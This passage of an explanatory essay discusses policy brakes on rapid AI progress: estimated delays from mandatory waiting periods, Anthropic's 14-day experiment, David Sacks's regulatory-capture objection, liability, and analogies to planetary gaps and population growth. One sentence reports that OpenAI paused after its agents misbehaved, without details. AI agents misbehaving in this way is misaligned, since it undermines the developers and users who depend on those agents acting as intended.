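The AI Futures Project finds the same pattern with a more detailed model, in which the rule begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The table shows its median estimates, which Lifland calls highly uncertain.

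| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. If this continued throughout a takeoff, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by more than the six-week delay to pretraining does, because it would apply to every new frontier model. The first row therefore depends on Anthropic continuing the experiment, which it has so far not promised to do.

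Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would reduce the constant in the software loop's growth law without changing the exponent, so progress would be slower but could still run away. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project argues for pausing now and trying to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first if democracies stopped.

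David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects to regulation of this kind. VandeHei and Allen report that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while makers of small custom models can't. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he had said in September that companies were free to slow down on their own, and that they should be disciplined by product liability, the risk of having to pay for harm, rather than by a system of government approval.

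His objection is strongest against compulsory audits and risk assessments, which could be expensive for a small company if the law covered it. It is less convincing against the waiting period, which would apply only to much stronger frontier models and would burden the leading developers most. Liability might also work poorly here, because courts award damages after harm occurs, and the wait is meant to give people time to find problems beforehand.

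### How little these brakes resemble a gap

The gap around a planet is only a loose analogy for a company's restraint. By the standard formula, when a planet in a deep, settled gap doubles its mass, the density of the gas around it falls to about a quarter. No such law relates a company's restraint to the capability of its models. OpenAI paused after its agents misbehaved, Anthropic delayed without an incident, and another company might respond to the same capabilities by training faster. More capable AI gives people stronger reasons to slow down, but it also makes winning the race more valuable.

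According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. If governments enforced this, growth could slow as models became stronger, somewhat as a planet's growth in a gap slows as the planet gains mass. By early December, however, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House, and there were no new laws.

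Human population is a closer precedent, because its runaway growth ended when people chose to have fewer children. But a couple could make that choice without waiting for anyone else, while an AI company that slows down alone may let a competitor go first.
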